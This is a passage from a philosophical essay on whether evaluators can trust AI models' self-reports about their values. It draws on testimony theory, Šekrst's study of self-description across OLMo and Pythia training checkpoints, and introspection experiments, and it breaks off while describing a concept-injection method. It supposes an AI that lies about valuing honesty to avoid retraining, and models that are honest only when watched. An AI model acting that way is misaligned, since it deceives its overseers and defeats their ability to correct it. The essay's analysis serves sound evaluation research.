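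He also argues that if speakers had no leaning towards truth, children would lie as often as not until they learned better. If hearers had no leaning towards belief, he says, they would believe nobody without positive evidence, and a person's testimony would have no more authority than his dreams.

Reid thinks we may rely on this arrangement because it resembles perception. In perception, a sensation is a sign of something else, such as the hardness of a table, and nature both connects the two and teaches us to read the sign. We read faces and tones of voice in the same way. Words are different because people choose what they mean, and we have to learn those meanings, as a sailor learns to judge a ship's tonnage by sight. What we learn is useful only if the connections between signs and things hold, which they do in perception because nature's laws are regular and in speech because of veracity.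 Reid admits that nature, unlike a speaker, never lies. We can misread a sensation, but a speaker can mislead us even when we understand him perfectly.

So the default of trusting testimony depends on how speakers are made as well as on how hearers are. People plainly bring their credulity to chatbots, but that doesn't make a chatbot's words more likely to be true. Reid thought the default was fairly weak even among people. He says the natural authority of testimony is "very inconsiderable" compared with the strength it gains when many disinterested witnesses agree and could not have colluded.

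### Honesty as a function of speech

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nature, without God, might have given people these dispositions, along with some sense of when not to trust a speaker. Alvin Plantinga, in *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), uses the idea of a design plan, which could come from God or from evolution. Roughly, a belief has warrant if the believer's faculties produce it while working properly, in the sort of environment they suit, according to a plan that aims at truth and is good at reaching it. A language model literally has designers, but their plan could aim at truth and still be bad at reaching it, which would fail Plantinga's last condition.

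Peter Graham's *Testimonial Entitlement and the Function of Comprehension* (2010) distinguishes designed functions from etiological functions. A tool's designed function is what its maker intended it to do, even if, like many failed inventions, it never does it. An etiological function is an effect that explains why a kind of thing persists. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood, so pumping blood is an etiological function of the heart. Making a noise is not, because it doesn't explain why hearts exist. A thing can have an etiological function only if some earlier thing of its kind performed it.

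Graham argues that giving hearers true beliefs is an etiological function of assertion. He builds on Coady's thought experiment about Martians whose reports turn out false whenever anyone checks them, and on Ruth Millikan's work on language. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Speakers make assertions largely to influence what hearers believe.
2. If assertions never gave hearers true beliefs, hearers would stop believing them.
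3. If hearers stopped believing them, speakers would have little reason to make them.
4. Speakers do keep making them, so assertions must give hearers true beliefs often enough to keep the practice going.

The step from "often enough" to "usually" needs more support. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2016) gives the example of rabbits, whose danger detectors may set off far more false alarms than real ones and still keep rabbits alive. Speakers and hearers also have conflicting interests. *Testimony, Trust, and Social Norms* (Graham 2012) describes Faulkner's "testimony game", in which the receiver wants the truth but the sender wants influence.

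Graham answers that hearers filter what they are told. Sixteen-month-olds pay extra attention to someone who calls a cup a dog, and three- and four-year-olds are readier to believe speakers who have been right before. Older hearers also check whether a story is consistent with itself and with what they already know. Filtering screens out some falsehoods and discourages others, since people who get caught lying lose standing. However, *Assertions* (2025), a reply to Graham's later work, argues that assertions held in check by deterrents will often not be strong evidence of what the speaker believes. If Graham is right, the combined capacity to understand and filter speech has the function of reliably forming true beliefs. A hearer is then entitled to the beliefs it produces when it works normally, even without any argument for them.

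Graham allows that a brain in a vat is still entitled to its beliefs, because its capacities work as they should even in the wrong conditions. Someone who mistakes a chatbot's message for a person's might be entitled to believe it for the same reason. This doesn't much help an evaluator, who knows that the speaker is a model and wants to find out whether what it says is true. The evaluator needs something to make the model's statements accurate, as feedback from hearers does for human assertions.

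### The case for trained honesty

The best argument that training can do this starts from the fact that people wrote most of the text models learn from. If Reid and Graham are right, most of what those people sincerely asserted was true, or at least true often enough for readers to keep believing it. To predict such text well, a model has to learn many of the regularities between what people say and how things are, so it gets some of the benefits of human honesty without having the instinct to tell the truth.

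Developers can reward true answers directly, and many try to, whereas natural selection rewarded truth only when it helped survival and reproduction. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, a published description of the character the company wants them to have, makes honesty a central requirement. A model also lacks many of the usual human motives for lying, such as the wish to hide a debt or a love affair. If Reid is right that even the worst people lie only when tempted, a speaker with fewer temptations should be more honest.

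The last part of the argument is that honesty may generalize. Graders can check a model's answers about arithmetic, computer code and geography. If they reward the model for accuracy on thousands of such questions, it might learn a general habit of reporting what its internal states represent as true, and carry this habit over to questions nobody can check. People seem to do something like this. A child whose parents scold her for lying about a broken vase may grow up to be truthful about things her parents will never find out.

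I think a sceptic should take this last part most seriously. The inheritance from human text gives much less support to self-reports, because the subject changes. When someone writes "I value honesty" in a letter, the sentence is evidence about the writer. A model that learns to produce the sentence from a million letters has learned something about people who write letters. Training can also create its own temptation by rewarding reassuring answers.

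### What training selects

Graham's account suggests testing the argument by asking which effect of a model's earlier outputs explains why it produces a given output now. When graders can check an answer, as with the boiling point of water, its truth is part of the explanation. But if they could not check whether the model values honesty, they rated "I value honesty" highly because they approved of it, and its truth does not help explain why the model says it now.

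Suppose a developer trains two models to give the same answers about their values. Further training makes one honest under pressure, while the other is honest only when it expects someone to check. Both say "I value honesty", so an evaluator can't tell from that sentence which model is which. The developer may have meant the sentence to be true of both models, but that intention only gives the sentence a designed function, which it can fail to perform.

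A defender of trained honesty could reply that the developer normally trains the conduct and the description together. Low pressure causes both a falling barometer and a storm, so the barometer helps predict the storm. Similarly, a developer who wants an honest model will try to make it honest and also train it to describe itself as honest. I agree that this makes the report some evidence of honesty. But the evaluator needs to know whether the developer succeeded, and the report helps with that only if the model would have given a different report if the developer had failed.

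A model's general habit of accuracy could give us reason to trust what it says about its own values, if the habit extends to those statements. Whether it does is an empirical question, and knowing where models' statements about themselves come from would help answer it.

### Where self-descriptions enter a model

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced one family of such statements, about consciousness and inner life, throughout training. This required models whose developers had published checkpoints, or copies saved during training, so she used Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia was trained on the Pile, a collection of text assembled before chatbot transcripts were common, while OLMo 2's later training data includes them. She examined 66 checkpoints from pretraining, 34 from a Pythia model with 410 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network) and 32 from an OLMo 2 model with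 about a billion.

She then followed OLMo 2 through three post-training stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict the replies in a small set of selected dialogues. In preference optimization, developers adjust it towards the better of two answers. In the final stage, which produced the released model, it was trained on questions with checkable answers.

Šekrst gave the models a fixed set of forty items and collected about 90,000 continuations. The core of the set was ten statements, including "I am conscious", "I have preferences of my own" and "I am afraid of being shut down". She put each in five settings: a plain question, a story in which someone asks a chatbot the question, a quoted sentence whose source the model has to name, a third-person report, and a question that follows the statement "You are a system with no inner life whatsoever." She also counted how often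 typical phrases occur in two bodies of pretraining text and two of post-training text.

The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in the Pile's 383 billion tokens (word-sized pieces of text). In Dolma, a close stand-in for OLMo 2's pretraining text, it occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens, compared with about 2,664 times per billion in the fine-tuning dialogues and 4,907 in the preference data. Pretraining on four trillion tokens did not make the phrase a default for OLMo 2, which learned it from fine-tuning on about 0.65 billion. This contradicts Šekrst's prediction that models would pick up the phrase from web text written since chatbots became popular.

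Before post-training, the models could write about machines that describe themselves, but they rarely wrote in the first person as an AI. Only 62 of 42,500 continuations from the smaller Pythia model contained a first-person description as an AI, and on inspection all 62 were accidental. The OLMo 2 base model produced 765, but 74 percent of these came in the setting that asked for a story about a chatbot. Supervised fine-tuning made the chatbot character the default speaker. Preference optimization then halved how often the model affirmed the statements when asked plainly.

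The format of the conversation had a surprisingly large effect. Developers train chat models with invisible markers that show whose turn it is to speak. When Šekrst removed these and gave the post-trained models plain text, most of their trained self-description disappeared:

| Share of OLMo 2's continuations | Base model | After fine-tuning | After preference optimization | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
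| Describe the speaker as an AI, chat format | – | 31.1% | 33.5% | 33.8% |
| Describe the speaker as an AI, plain text | 1.8% | 7.1% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Affirm when asked plainly, chat format | – | 25.2% | 12.4% | 8.0% |
| Affirm when asked plainly, plain text | 30.0% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 32.4% |
| Deny after "no inner life", chat format | – | 96.0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Deny after "no inner life", plain text | 53.6% | 52.8% | 50.0% | 48.8% |

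The wording of the request mattered too. The released model said no in 23 of 25 tries when asked "Are you conscious?" in the chat format. It said no in 15 and yes in 9 when asked for one word and no hedging, and yes in 19 when told to ignore its guidelines and answer plainly. When asked for a diary entry as itself, it described a human day in 24 of 25 tries, with walks by the river and jogs through the park.

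These results suggest that an evaluator who tells a model to drop its guidelines, hoping to learn its real values, may only replace one cue with another. If a model's honesty also depends on the chat format, even a true report of that honesty might not cover what the model does during long computer tasks that look nothing like a chat.

### Reference and causation

Šekrst uses these findings to ask when a model's statement about itself is evidence for what it says. She sets two conditions:

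- **Reference.** A first-person report is about the system that produces it only if "I" picks out that system.
- **Causation.** A report is testimonial evidence for a state only if that state plays a part in producing the report.

Šekrst's example of a failure of causation is a recording. If you hear a tape of someone saying that it is raining, you learn nothing about today's weather, even if the speaker was sincere and right at the time. Reference fails in the base models, because their "I" belongs to whichever character fits the text. In the released model, "I" may well refer to the system, and Šekrst doesn't argue otherwise. She objects that the model's answers change with the setting and that nobody has shown them to depend on the state they describe. During preference optimization, annotators compare strings of text and have no access to the model's inner states. If some of the model's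 denials were false, the process would not detect this, and the model would go on denying at the same rate.

She concludes from this only that no one has shown that the models meet the causation condition. They may still meet it, because an inner state could help produce a sentence even when we can fully account for where the sentence came from. To show that they meet it, someone would have to identify the state independently, change it while keeping the prompt the same, and see whether the report changes. A few experiments have begun to do this in larger models.

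By this argument, anyone who cites a model's stated fear of shutdown as evidence that it has feelings, or its denial as evidence that it has none, is citing its training data. Hedging is no better as evidence. OLMo 2 hedged in only 12 of 1,250 continuations, while Anthropic's constitution asks Claude to express uncertainty about its consciousness, and Šekrst counts either pattern as a trained policy. When a model is asked about its values, a developer may likewise have chosen the answer, whether it is "I would never deceive you" or "I can't be sure I wouldn't." The more modest answer sounds more credible but is not necessarily better evidence.

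It's unclear how much of this applies to current models' statements about their values. Šekrst's models had at most 1.4 billion parameters and much less post-training than leading assistants get. She classified the answers by matching word patterns in their first 300 characters, and some of the results from the chat questions rest on 25 samples. She cites a study by DeTure that found trained denial of consciousness across 115 models from more than 25 providers, so the pattern isn't limited to small models. But her data can't rule out that a larger model could have a steadier picture of itself.

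The change of subject from consciousness to values matters more, and it partly favours the models. Nobody knows how to check from outside whether a model is conscious, so annotators can only choose an answer they like. Values, as defined here, are dispositions to act, and people can observe at least some of what a model does. Developers could therefore reward true self-reports about values, which nobody can yet do for consciousness. Her counts don't show whether any developer has done so, but they show how little text it takes to install a self-description when nobody checks it.

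### Aren't people taught what to say about themselves too?

Children also learn approved answers from their parents, such as that they are sorry or that they like sharing, often before either is true. If a statement were no evidence because the speaker had been taught to say it, human self-reports would be no evidence either.

Šekrst accepts that people learn all their talk about feelings from others. She thinks this talk still counts as evidence because there is independent reason to think it depends on the feelings. For instance, people report stronger sensations as a stimulus gets stronger, and certain kinds of brain damage disrupt these reports in ways that researchers can study. This answer works well for pain but less well for honesty, since no one can vary a person's honesty the way they can vary a painful stimulus.

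For values, the better answer is upbringing. When a child says "I always share" while hiding a toy behind her back, an adult who hears the sentence and sees the toy corrects her. This happens over many years, often in situations that nobody planned, and the adults have to live with the result. The child can respond by changing what she says or what she does, and either change makes her words match her actions better. She also has wants and habits before she has words for them, so the words have something to refer to.

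Post-training can easily lack this connection. One grader may score a model's description of itself as a piece of text, while another scores its conduct in a different conversation, perhaps for a different purpose. The description and the conduct may both improve without anyone comparing them.

Upbringing doesn't always make people honest either. Plenty of people who say they value honesty lie when it suits them, and job applicants know they are expected to say they value it. Šekrst cites a paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people confidently explain their own behaviour in ways that can't be tracking its real causes. So people's reports about their values may deserve less default trust than their reports about breakfast or a headache. That is a reason to be more careful with what people say about their values, and it makes those reports a poor precedent for trusting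 a model's.

Developers could build the missing connection into training. They could ask a model what it would do in a given situation, put it in that situation, and reward the prediction only if it comes true. If they did this widely enough, the truth of the model's self-reports would help explain why it makes them, and giving true information would become one of their functions in Graham's sense. This would work best for situations developers can stage, and less well for predictions about what the model would do if it could escape retraining and believed nobody was watching. An evaluator who knew a developer had trained a model this way would have good reason to take its self-reports more seriously. But that knowledge would be independent evidence about how the model came to make them, which is what a local reductionist asks for.

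## Is intelligible speech enough to earn default trust?

In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge argued that hearers may trust a speaker by default if they understand what the speaker presents as true, even if they know nothing about human nature. This basis looks much more promising for AI than Reid's natural dispositions, because a language model's answers are nearly always easy to understand. If Burge is right, an evaluator could start by believing "I value honesty" simply because it is a clear sentence presented as true.

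### Burge's argument

Burge's version of Presumptive Right is called the Acceptance Principle. Graham sets out Burge's argument for it roughly as follows, with the principle itself as the last step:

1. If a message is intelligible, that is a sign that it comes from a rational source.
2. If a source is rational, that is a sign that what it presents as true is true.
3. So if a message is intelligible, that is a sign that it is true.
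4. So a hearer is entitled to accept an intelligible message, unless there are stronger reasons not to.

Burge supports step 1 by arguing that only something with beliefs and intentions can express a thought that is true or false, and that beliefs and intentions must be responsive to reasons. He supports step 2 by arguing that a rational being forms mostly true beliefs in normal conditions, corrects its mistakes, and doesn't make claims about things it knows nothing about. Each sign can mislead, so the entitlement is only a default. None of the steps refers to human beings, so the source could be, in Graham's words, "a human, a Martian or an intelligent blob".

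"Entitled" is a technical term here. Burge calls whatever makes a belief well founded a "warrant", and he distinguishes warrants that involve reasons, which he calls justifications, from warrants that don't, which he calls entitlements. If you work out from the lit window that your neighbour is home, you have a justification, because you reasoned from a premise. If you see a red ball and believe that it is there, you have an entitlement, which depends on your eyesight working properly and being reliable in normal conditions. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Cognition through Understanding*, a review of Burge's collected papers, suggests that this distinction lays the groundwork for most of his arguments in the book. Burge first drew the distinction by asking whether the believer has access to the reasons. Graham (2018), in *Testimony and the Scope of the Apriori*, reports that Burge now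 asks only whether reasons are at work in the belief, accessible or not.

Burge's four steps are therefore a philosopher's explanation of why hearers are entitled to believe what they understand, and he doesn't expect hearers to go through them. An evaluator could rely on this entitlement without an argument that the model is reliable, but only if the explanation is correct and covers models.

### What Burge withdrew

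In 1993 Burge also claimed that testimony can sometimes give people a priori knowledge, meaning knowledge that isn't supported by experience. He thought that hearing or reading the words might only trigger your understanding, much as a diagram on a blackboard can help you grasp a proof without being evidence for the theorem. If so, a pupil who accepts Pythagoras's theorem from someone who can prove it could know it a priori without having seen the proof. Burge also imagined beings whose assertions pass straight into one another's brains, so that they understand each other without using their senses.

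By 2011 he had changed his mind. He now thinks that perceiving words accurately is part of what makes people good at understanding each other, so perception contributes to the warrant and doesn't just trigger it. The telepathic beings might have a priori warrant, but people don't communicate that way. On his revised view, our warrant from testimony is always empirical, though only "barely empirical".

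Anna-Sara Malmgren objected in 2006 that we can know someone made an assertion only by inferring it from the belief that a particular person made it, and that this belief depends on experience. Graham replies that we can learn what someone asserted by understanding it and who asserted it by looking, so neither piece of knowledge has to depend on the other. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge*, none of Burge's critics had identified the problem that eventually changed his mind.

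Burge still holds that communication is reliable because of the nature of reason, as the four steps are meant to show, and this matters more to the evaluator than his retraction. *A Priori Testimony Revisited* (Malmgren 2013) distinguishes two default entitlements in Burge's account, one to rely on your understanding of a message and one to rely on the rationality of its source. Burge changed his mind about the support for our understanding, but an evaluator reading a model's answer on a screen rarely has trouble understanding it and has more difficulty deciding whether to rely on the rationality of its source.

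### Computer printouts

Burge applied his ideas to machines in "Computer Proof, Apriori Knowledge, and Other Minds" (1998). His main case was the four colour theorem, which states that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring regions share a colour. Duede and Davey report in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* that Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to checking 1,834 graphs (networks of points and lines). A supercomputer took more than a month to check them. The full proof is too long for any human to go through.

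The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko concluded that mathematicians know the four-color theorem only in the way scientists know the result of an experiment. In his view, they rely on an extra premise, that carefully written programs reliably produce true outputs, and only experience can support it.

Burge disagreed, and Duede and Davey explain why by comparing the computer to memory. A mathematician in the middle of a long proof can use an intermediate result she remembers proving without first testing her memory, and her paper won't include a premise about how reliable her memory is. Burge counts memory as a resource for rationality, and he holds that we should believe such resources, other things equal. Unlike a thermometer, which takes more than reasoning to consult, Appel and Haken's program is also such a resource, because it checks each case as they would have, only much faster. Burge concludes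 that we have an "apriori prima facie entitlement to accept intelligible presentations-as-true" that the printouts express. Appel and Haken would lose this entitlement if they learned that the computer was faulty, but they didn't first have to show that it was working.

Burge treats Appel and Haken's computer as an extension of its users' reasoning. He contrasts it with a mathematical genius whose explanations nobody can follow. We might believe the genius because of past successes, but we would not have the a priori warrant that Appel and Haken have. Duede and Davey think language models are more like the genius. Developers understand the procedure that trains a model, but in general nobody can say what procedure the trained model follows to reach an answer. Duede and Davey would accept a model's proof if a separate program checked every inference as a human would. The entitlement would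 then come from the checker, whose workings people understand.

Such a checker cannot verify a self-report about values. A proof can be checked from what is written on the page, but whether a model values honesty depends on what it would do in situations that may not have arisen yet, so no chain of inferences can establish it from the words "I value honesty." The comparison with Appel and Haken's computer also fails because their program had no motive to print a false result.

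However, Duede and Davey's restriction applies only to purely rational warrant. A defender of default trust could drop the comparison with the four colour program and apply the Acceptance Principle directly to a model, as we would to a person. Burge's reasoning would then require the model to be a rational source.

### Is there a rational source behind the words?

Chatbots cast doubt on step 1 because they produce intelligible sentences, yet many people deny that chatbots have beliefs or intentions. Some philosophers would also deny that the sentences mean anything. Fintan Mallory sets out this problem of bot speech in *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (2023). On widely accepted theories, words have meaning because speakers intend to communicate something or follow the conventions of a language. If chatbots do neither, their outputs should be meaningless, yet people understand and learn from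 them.

Mallory proposes that chatbot outputs are literally meaningless, and that users engage in a kind of make-believe that they are meaningful. Make-believe can convey real information. If someone tells you that a town is on the heel of Italy, you pretend that Italy is a boot and learn where the town is. This works only because Italy really is shaped like a boot. Similarly, someone who pretends that a model has told them something will learn from it only if the model's outputs are suitably connected to the facts, and pretending does not entitle them to assume that connection.

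Others would reply that a model's words inherit their meaning from human use. Hilary Putnam pointed out that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but "elm" still meant elm when he said it because other English speakers could tell the difference. A language model learned the word "honesty" from a great many people who used it to talk about honesty, so the word plausibly still means honesty when the model produces it, even if the model has no communicative intentions.

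This reply is plausible, but it doesn't help Burge much. If a sentence gets its meaning from how other people have used its words, then its intelligibility is a sign that rational people were involved somewhere in its history, but not necessarily that whatever is now producing it is rational. A parrot that has learned to say "It's raining" produces an intelligible English sentence, but nobody would believe it was raining because the parrot said so.

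Burge allows that something can look like an assertion without being one. He holds that hearers may rely on conditions being normal unless they have reason to think otherwise. Graham suggests that the normal conditions for understanding speech are those in which our ability to understand it evolved and each of us learned a language. All the speakers in those conditions were human. An evaluator knows that the speaker is a model, which seems to be a reason to think conditions are not normal. A defender of Burge could answer that the relevant feature of those speakers was their rationality, and that their being human was incidental. Burge has to take this view if his argument is to cover Martians. But then the evaluator needs some reason to think that the model is rational too, and the intelligibility of its sentences doesn't provide one by itself.

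Current models prove theorems, find faults in long programs and change their approach when the first one fails, which is better evidence of rationality than fluent sentences. If we assume that such a system is rational in the sense Burge needs, its answers come from something that responds to reasons, and we can ask whether that makes them sincere.

### Why would a rational speaker be sincere?

Burge saw that lying poses a problem for step 2, because it is often in the speaker's interest and can be rational. He answers that one of reason's functions is to present the truth independently of anybody's interests. A liar may be rational overall, but the lie "occasions a disunity among functions of reason", because the liar's practical reasoning works against that function. Burge concludes that a hearer may presume a speaker is sincere unless there is some special reason to suspect that the speaker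 is acting on special interests.

Graham accepts the Acceptance Principle and thinks speakers are reliably sincere in normal conditions. But he doubts that the nature of reason explains this.

One doubt is that a thing can have a function and still fail at it most of the time, as the danger detectors in Graham's rabbits may. So even if reason has the function of presenting truth to other people, it doesn't follow that rational speakers usually tell the truth. They might do so just often enough for reason to keep that function.

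Another doubt is about competence. Graham compares communication to memory, which is reliable only if what goes into it is true. Much of what people tell us comes from what they have seen and heard, and since 2003 Burge has accepted that perception is not inherently reliable, even in normal conditions. A rational and sincere speaker could therefore pass on a false belief, and nothing in the nature of reason guarantees that this is rare. A model's reports about its values depend on the information it has about its own dispositions. That information could be poor even if the model reasons very well, and good reasoning from poor information often leads to false conclusions.

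Graham's remaining doubt, the most important one for the evaluator, is about sincerity. Burge argues that reason presents truth regardless of interests, because reasons for belief don't depend on who benefits. In one of Graham's illustrations, two scientists are competing for a prize that one will win if an experiment comes out positive and the other if it comes out negative. Once the result is in, both have the same reason to believe it. Similarly, if a wife persuades herself, against plenty of evidence, that her husband is not having an affair, she is irrational in one respect, even if she is happier for it.

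Graham agrees with Burge about these cases, but he thinks they only show that reason has the function of presenting truth to the person who is reasoning, which he calls its impersonal function. They don't show that reason also has a transpersonal function, that of presenting truth to others. According to Graham, Burge uses both words for the same thing. Both the winning and the losing scientist ought to believe the result, but the example doesn't show what either of them has reason to tell a journalist.

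Graham uses a comparison from David Owens to show why it matters that asserting is an action and believing is not. Someone who believes something against the evidence because the belief is useful has failed at reasoning, but someone who naps instead of walking because she wants rest more than fresh air has not. Burge has to treat a liar like the believer, but Graham thinks the liar is more like the napper. The liar, whose beliefs may be perfectly rational, has a reason to tell the truth but acts on a stronger reason to lie.

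Graham considers a reply on Burge's behalf. Unlike naps, assertions express beliefs, and the function of theoretical reason is to get beliefs right, so perhaps that function extends to assertions too. Graham finds this suggestive but doesn't think it works, because a person still decides for practical reasons whether to express a belief and whether to speak truthfully. Someone who lies to a murderer about where a friend is hiding doesn't seem to be reasoning badly.

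Suppose that an AI system's strongest aim is to go on operating with its present values, and that it would deceive its developers to do so. An evaluator asks whether it would do this. The system understands the question, works out that a candid answer would lead to retraining, and answers that it values honesty. The answer is intelligible, and the system is rational by any standard that doesn't already include honesty. Better reasoning would probably make it right more often about chemistry, but would also make its false answer more convincing. Burge could insist that its rationality is compromised in one respect, but the evaluator couldn't detect this flaw from what the system said, and the flaw wouldn't stop the system from giving that answer.

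Burge might say that the presumption of sincerity doesn't apply here because the evaluator has a special reason for suspicion. This is a fair defence of the principle, but it leaves the evaluator without a default. It may also seem to cancel the presumption too easily. The evaluator has no evidence that this particular model has bad aims, and nearly every speaker could have some interest in misleading us. If a merely possible interest were enough to cancel the presumption, we could hardly ever rely on it.

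Even someone who accepts all of Burge's steps faces a problem when an evaluator asks a model about its values, because those values determine whether the model has a reason to mislead. Presuming that it has no such reason already presumes much of what the evaluator wanted to find out. Most questions don't raise this problem. When you ask a stranger for directions, for example, you can presume that he has no reason to mislead you without presuming anything about where the station is.

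If Graham is right, the reliability of human testimony depends on contingent facts about how people live together. An evaluator would then have to ask whether similar facts hold for models, and could no longer use the argument from intelligibility to avoid that question.

### Could most reports in a language be false?

C. A. J. Coady, who accused Hume of circularity, also tried to argue from intelligibility to truth, but he relied on what it takes to understand a language. He reasoned that if testimony needs independent support, we should be able to imagine finding out that it has none because people's reports don't match the facts, and he asked whether we really can.

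Explorers from Earth could not have learned the language of his Martians, whose reports nearly always turn out false. To work out that a word means "tree", they would have to notice that Martians use it when there are trees around. If the Martians reported trees only where there were none, the explorers would have no grounds for translating the word as "tree". Martian children would have the same trouble learning the word from their parents. So if the explorers can understand the reports, the reports can't be nearly all false.

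Coady drew here on Donald Davidson, who argued that anyone interpreting an unfamiliar language must assume that its speakers are right about most things, an assumption known as the principle of charity. An interpreter has to work out what people believe and what their words mean at the same time, and can't begin without assuming that most of their beliefs are true.

But Davidson's principle is mainly about beliefs, and Coady needs a conclusion about reports. People could have mostly true beliefs and still lie a good deal, as long as they used words truthfully often enough for others to learn them. And even if most reports in a language are true, that tells us little about a particular speaker or subject, which is Fricker's point against global reductionism. Villagers might be accurate about the weather, the harvest and their neighbours' illnesses, but always exaggerate the age of their village.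 A visitor could learn what "old" and "village" mean from the many true things the villagers say about old people and other villages, and could then understand their claims about their own village and see that they were false.

"I value honesty" could be false in the same way. We understand "honesty" in a model's output because the model uses the word correctly elsewhere, for example when it explains why a character in a novel is dishonest. Suppose a model makes a million statements in a day, a hundred of them about its own values. If those hundred were false and the rest were true, 99.99 percent of its statements would be true. People would have no difficulty understanding the model, and they couldn't tell from its overall accuracy that it was wrong about itself.

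Coady's argument is even weaker for a model that speaks English. If the model's words get their meaning from human use, then the truthfulness of human speakers already makes the language possible to learn. A compulsive liar can speak perfectly clear English because other people don't lie compulsively. A model could likewise be intelligible however few of its own statements were true.

A follower of Davidson might answer that if a model's statements about its honesty never fitted its conduct, we should stop taking them at face value and look for an interpretation that makes them true. Perhaps "I" refers to the assistant character the model portrays, or "value" means something like "speak in favour of". On either reading, "I value honesty" could be true. But the evaluator wanted to know whether the model would deceive its developers, and neither reading answers that.

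## Do AI systems have special authority about themselves?

If you tell a doctor that your back hurts, she will hardly ever doubt it, but she will be much slower to take your word that you have slipped a disc. People get special credit when they speak about their own minds, which philosophers call first-person authority. This authority doesn't depend on how truthful speakers are in general, so it could give an evaluator a reason to believe a model that says "I value honesty" even if nothing supports trusting the model on other subjects. Whether a model has this authority depends on why people have it, and philosophers disagree about that.

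### Where the authority comes from

The most familiar explanation is privileged access, a way of knowing about yourself that observers lack even if they have the same information. A doctor can watch you wince and study a scan, but only you feel the pain. Some philosophers, such as D. M. Armstrong, think of this access as an inner sense that scans the mind much as the eyes scan a room. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) contrasts this with Peter Carruthers's view that people learn about their own attitudes by the same kind of inference they use on others. If Carruthers is right, people may have more evidence about themselves than observers do, but no better method for drawing conclusions from it.

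In *Speaking My Mind* (2004), Dorit Bar-On explains people's authority about their own minds without appealing to inner observation. A small child who wants a toy reaches for it and whines, and later learns to say "I want it" instead. Bar-On holds that the sentence expresses the want directly, as the reaching did, rather than reporting something the child found by looking inward. The sentence can still be true or false, but it makes no sense to ask for the child's evidence, because she isn't relying on any.

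Richard Moran, who also defends the assurance view of testimony, starts from an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you think about armies and treaties rather than searching your mind for a belief, and your conclusion settles what you believe. Philosophers call this transparency, because you look through the question about your mind to a question about the world. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Moran extends the idea to other attitudes that people hold for reasons. For example, you settle whether you value honesty by considering whether honesty is worth valuing. You then speak with authority because you have made up your mind, which no observer can do for you.

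### Pains and values

People have much less authority about their lasting values than about a present pain. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which Šekrst cites, Nisbett and Wilson describe asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered. In other studies, people who had only heard a situation described gave much the same explanations as people who had been in it. This suggests both groups relied on common beliefs about why people do things.

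Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know their own sensations, feelings and plans better than observers do. They doubted only that people know what causes their behaviour, but those causes include the values an evaluator asks about.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a professor, Juliet, who has studied the evidence on race and intelligence and sincerely argues that the races are equally intelligent. Yet black students never look bright to her on the first day of class, and she is surprised when one of them says something clever. If asked what she believes, she would give her considered judgment, which is a poor guide to how she treats her students. Schwitzgebel is also sceptical about people's ability to introspect on their present experience. He points out that most people think they see clearly across a wide area, when they see clearly only in a small region at the centre.

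All three explanations fit this difference between pains and values. There is no feeling of being honest that you could inspect the way you inspect a backache. Being honest doesn't make people announce that they are honest the way pain makes them cry out. And someone can decide after careful thought that honesty matters, and still lie when the truth would hurt them. So even if a model had all the first-person authority that people have, its claim to value honesty would deserve less trust than a person's claim that their back hurts.

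### What would introspection be in a model?

A model can say something true about itself without introspecting, if it learned the sentence in training. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, propose a modest standard for introspection, which requires that a report accurately describe an internal state and that a causal process link the state to the report. They think a model describing how it wrote a creative piece fails this standard, but a model can meet it by working out its own temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it picks each word. If its recent text is wild, the model can infer that the temperature is high, and the high temperature did help make the text wild.

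But anyone else who read the text could draw the same inference. Grace Kind points out on a personal blog that the model can also be wrong if someone tampers with the text. Suppose the temperature is high, but a user has written the model's last reply, a plain sentence about elephants. The model would then be estimating its temperature from words it didn't generate. The post *Introspection or entropy* compares this sort of self-knowledge to learning that you are angry by seeing your face in a mirror.

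Song, Lederman and colleagues, in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, therefore set a higher standard than Comșa and Shanahan's. They count a process as introspection only if it gives more reliable information about internal states than a third party could get with the same amount of computation or less. In their experiments, models that reasoned about their own temperature could seem to meet Comșa and Shanahan's standard while failing this one. The higher standard suits an evaluator, because a model's word adds little if outsiders can learn as much from the same text with no more computation.

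Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, had already proposed trying to build this ability. They wanted to know whether AI systems have states that matter morally, such as suffering, but saw that a model's answers might only imitate human text. They suggested training models on many questions about themselves whose answers researchers already know, while limiting training that rewards particular answers to the contested questions. They hoped the models would learn to base their answers on their own states and would keep doing so when nobody knew the answer. Researchers would check this by testing how consistent the reports were across contexts and between similar models, how well they held up under pressure, and whether evidence from inside the network supported them.

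Perez and Long's hope, like the argument for trained honesty, depends on generalization. But their proposal includes a way to test whether the model has generalized, provided that researchers can establish some of its internal states without asking it, for example by creating those states themselves.

### Noticing an injected concept

A language model processes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, its state is a long list of numbers, called its activations. Lindsey (2025), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, changed these numbers and asked the model whether it noticed. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) compares the method to neurosurgery. It works like this:

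1. Record the model's activations just before it responds to "Tell me about bread", and subtract its average activations for other words. The difference is a pattern *v* that represents bread.
2. Tell the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its activations. Ask whether it detects one and, if so, what the thought is about.
3. On some trials, add the pattern at one layer while the model reads the question and answers it. If *h* is the normal activity and *α* the strength of the injection, the new activity is *h* + *αv*. On control trials, add nothing.
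4. Count a success only if the model reports an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and then names the right concept.

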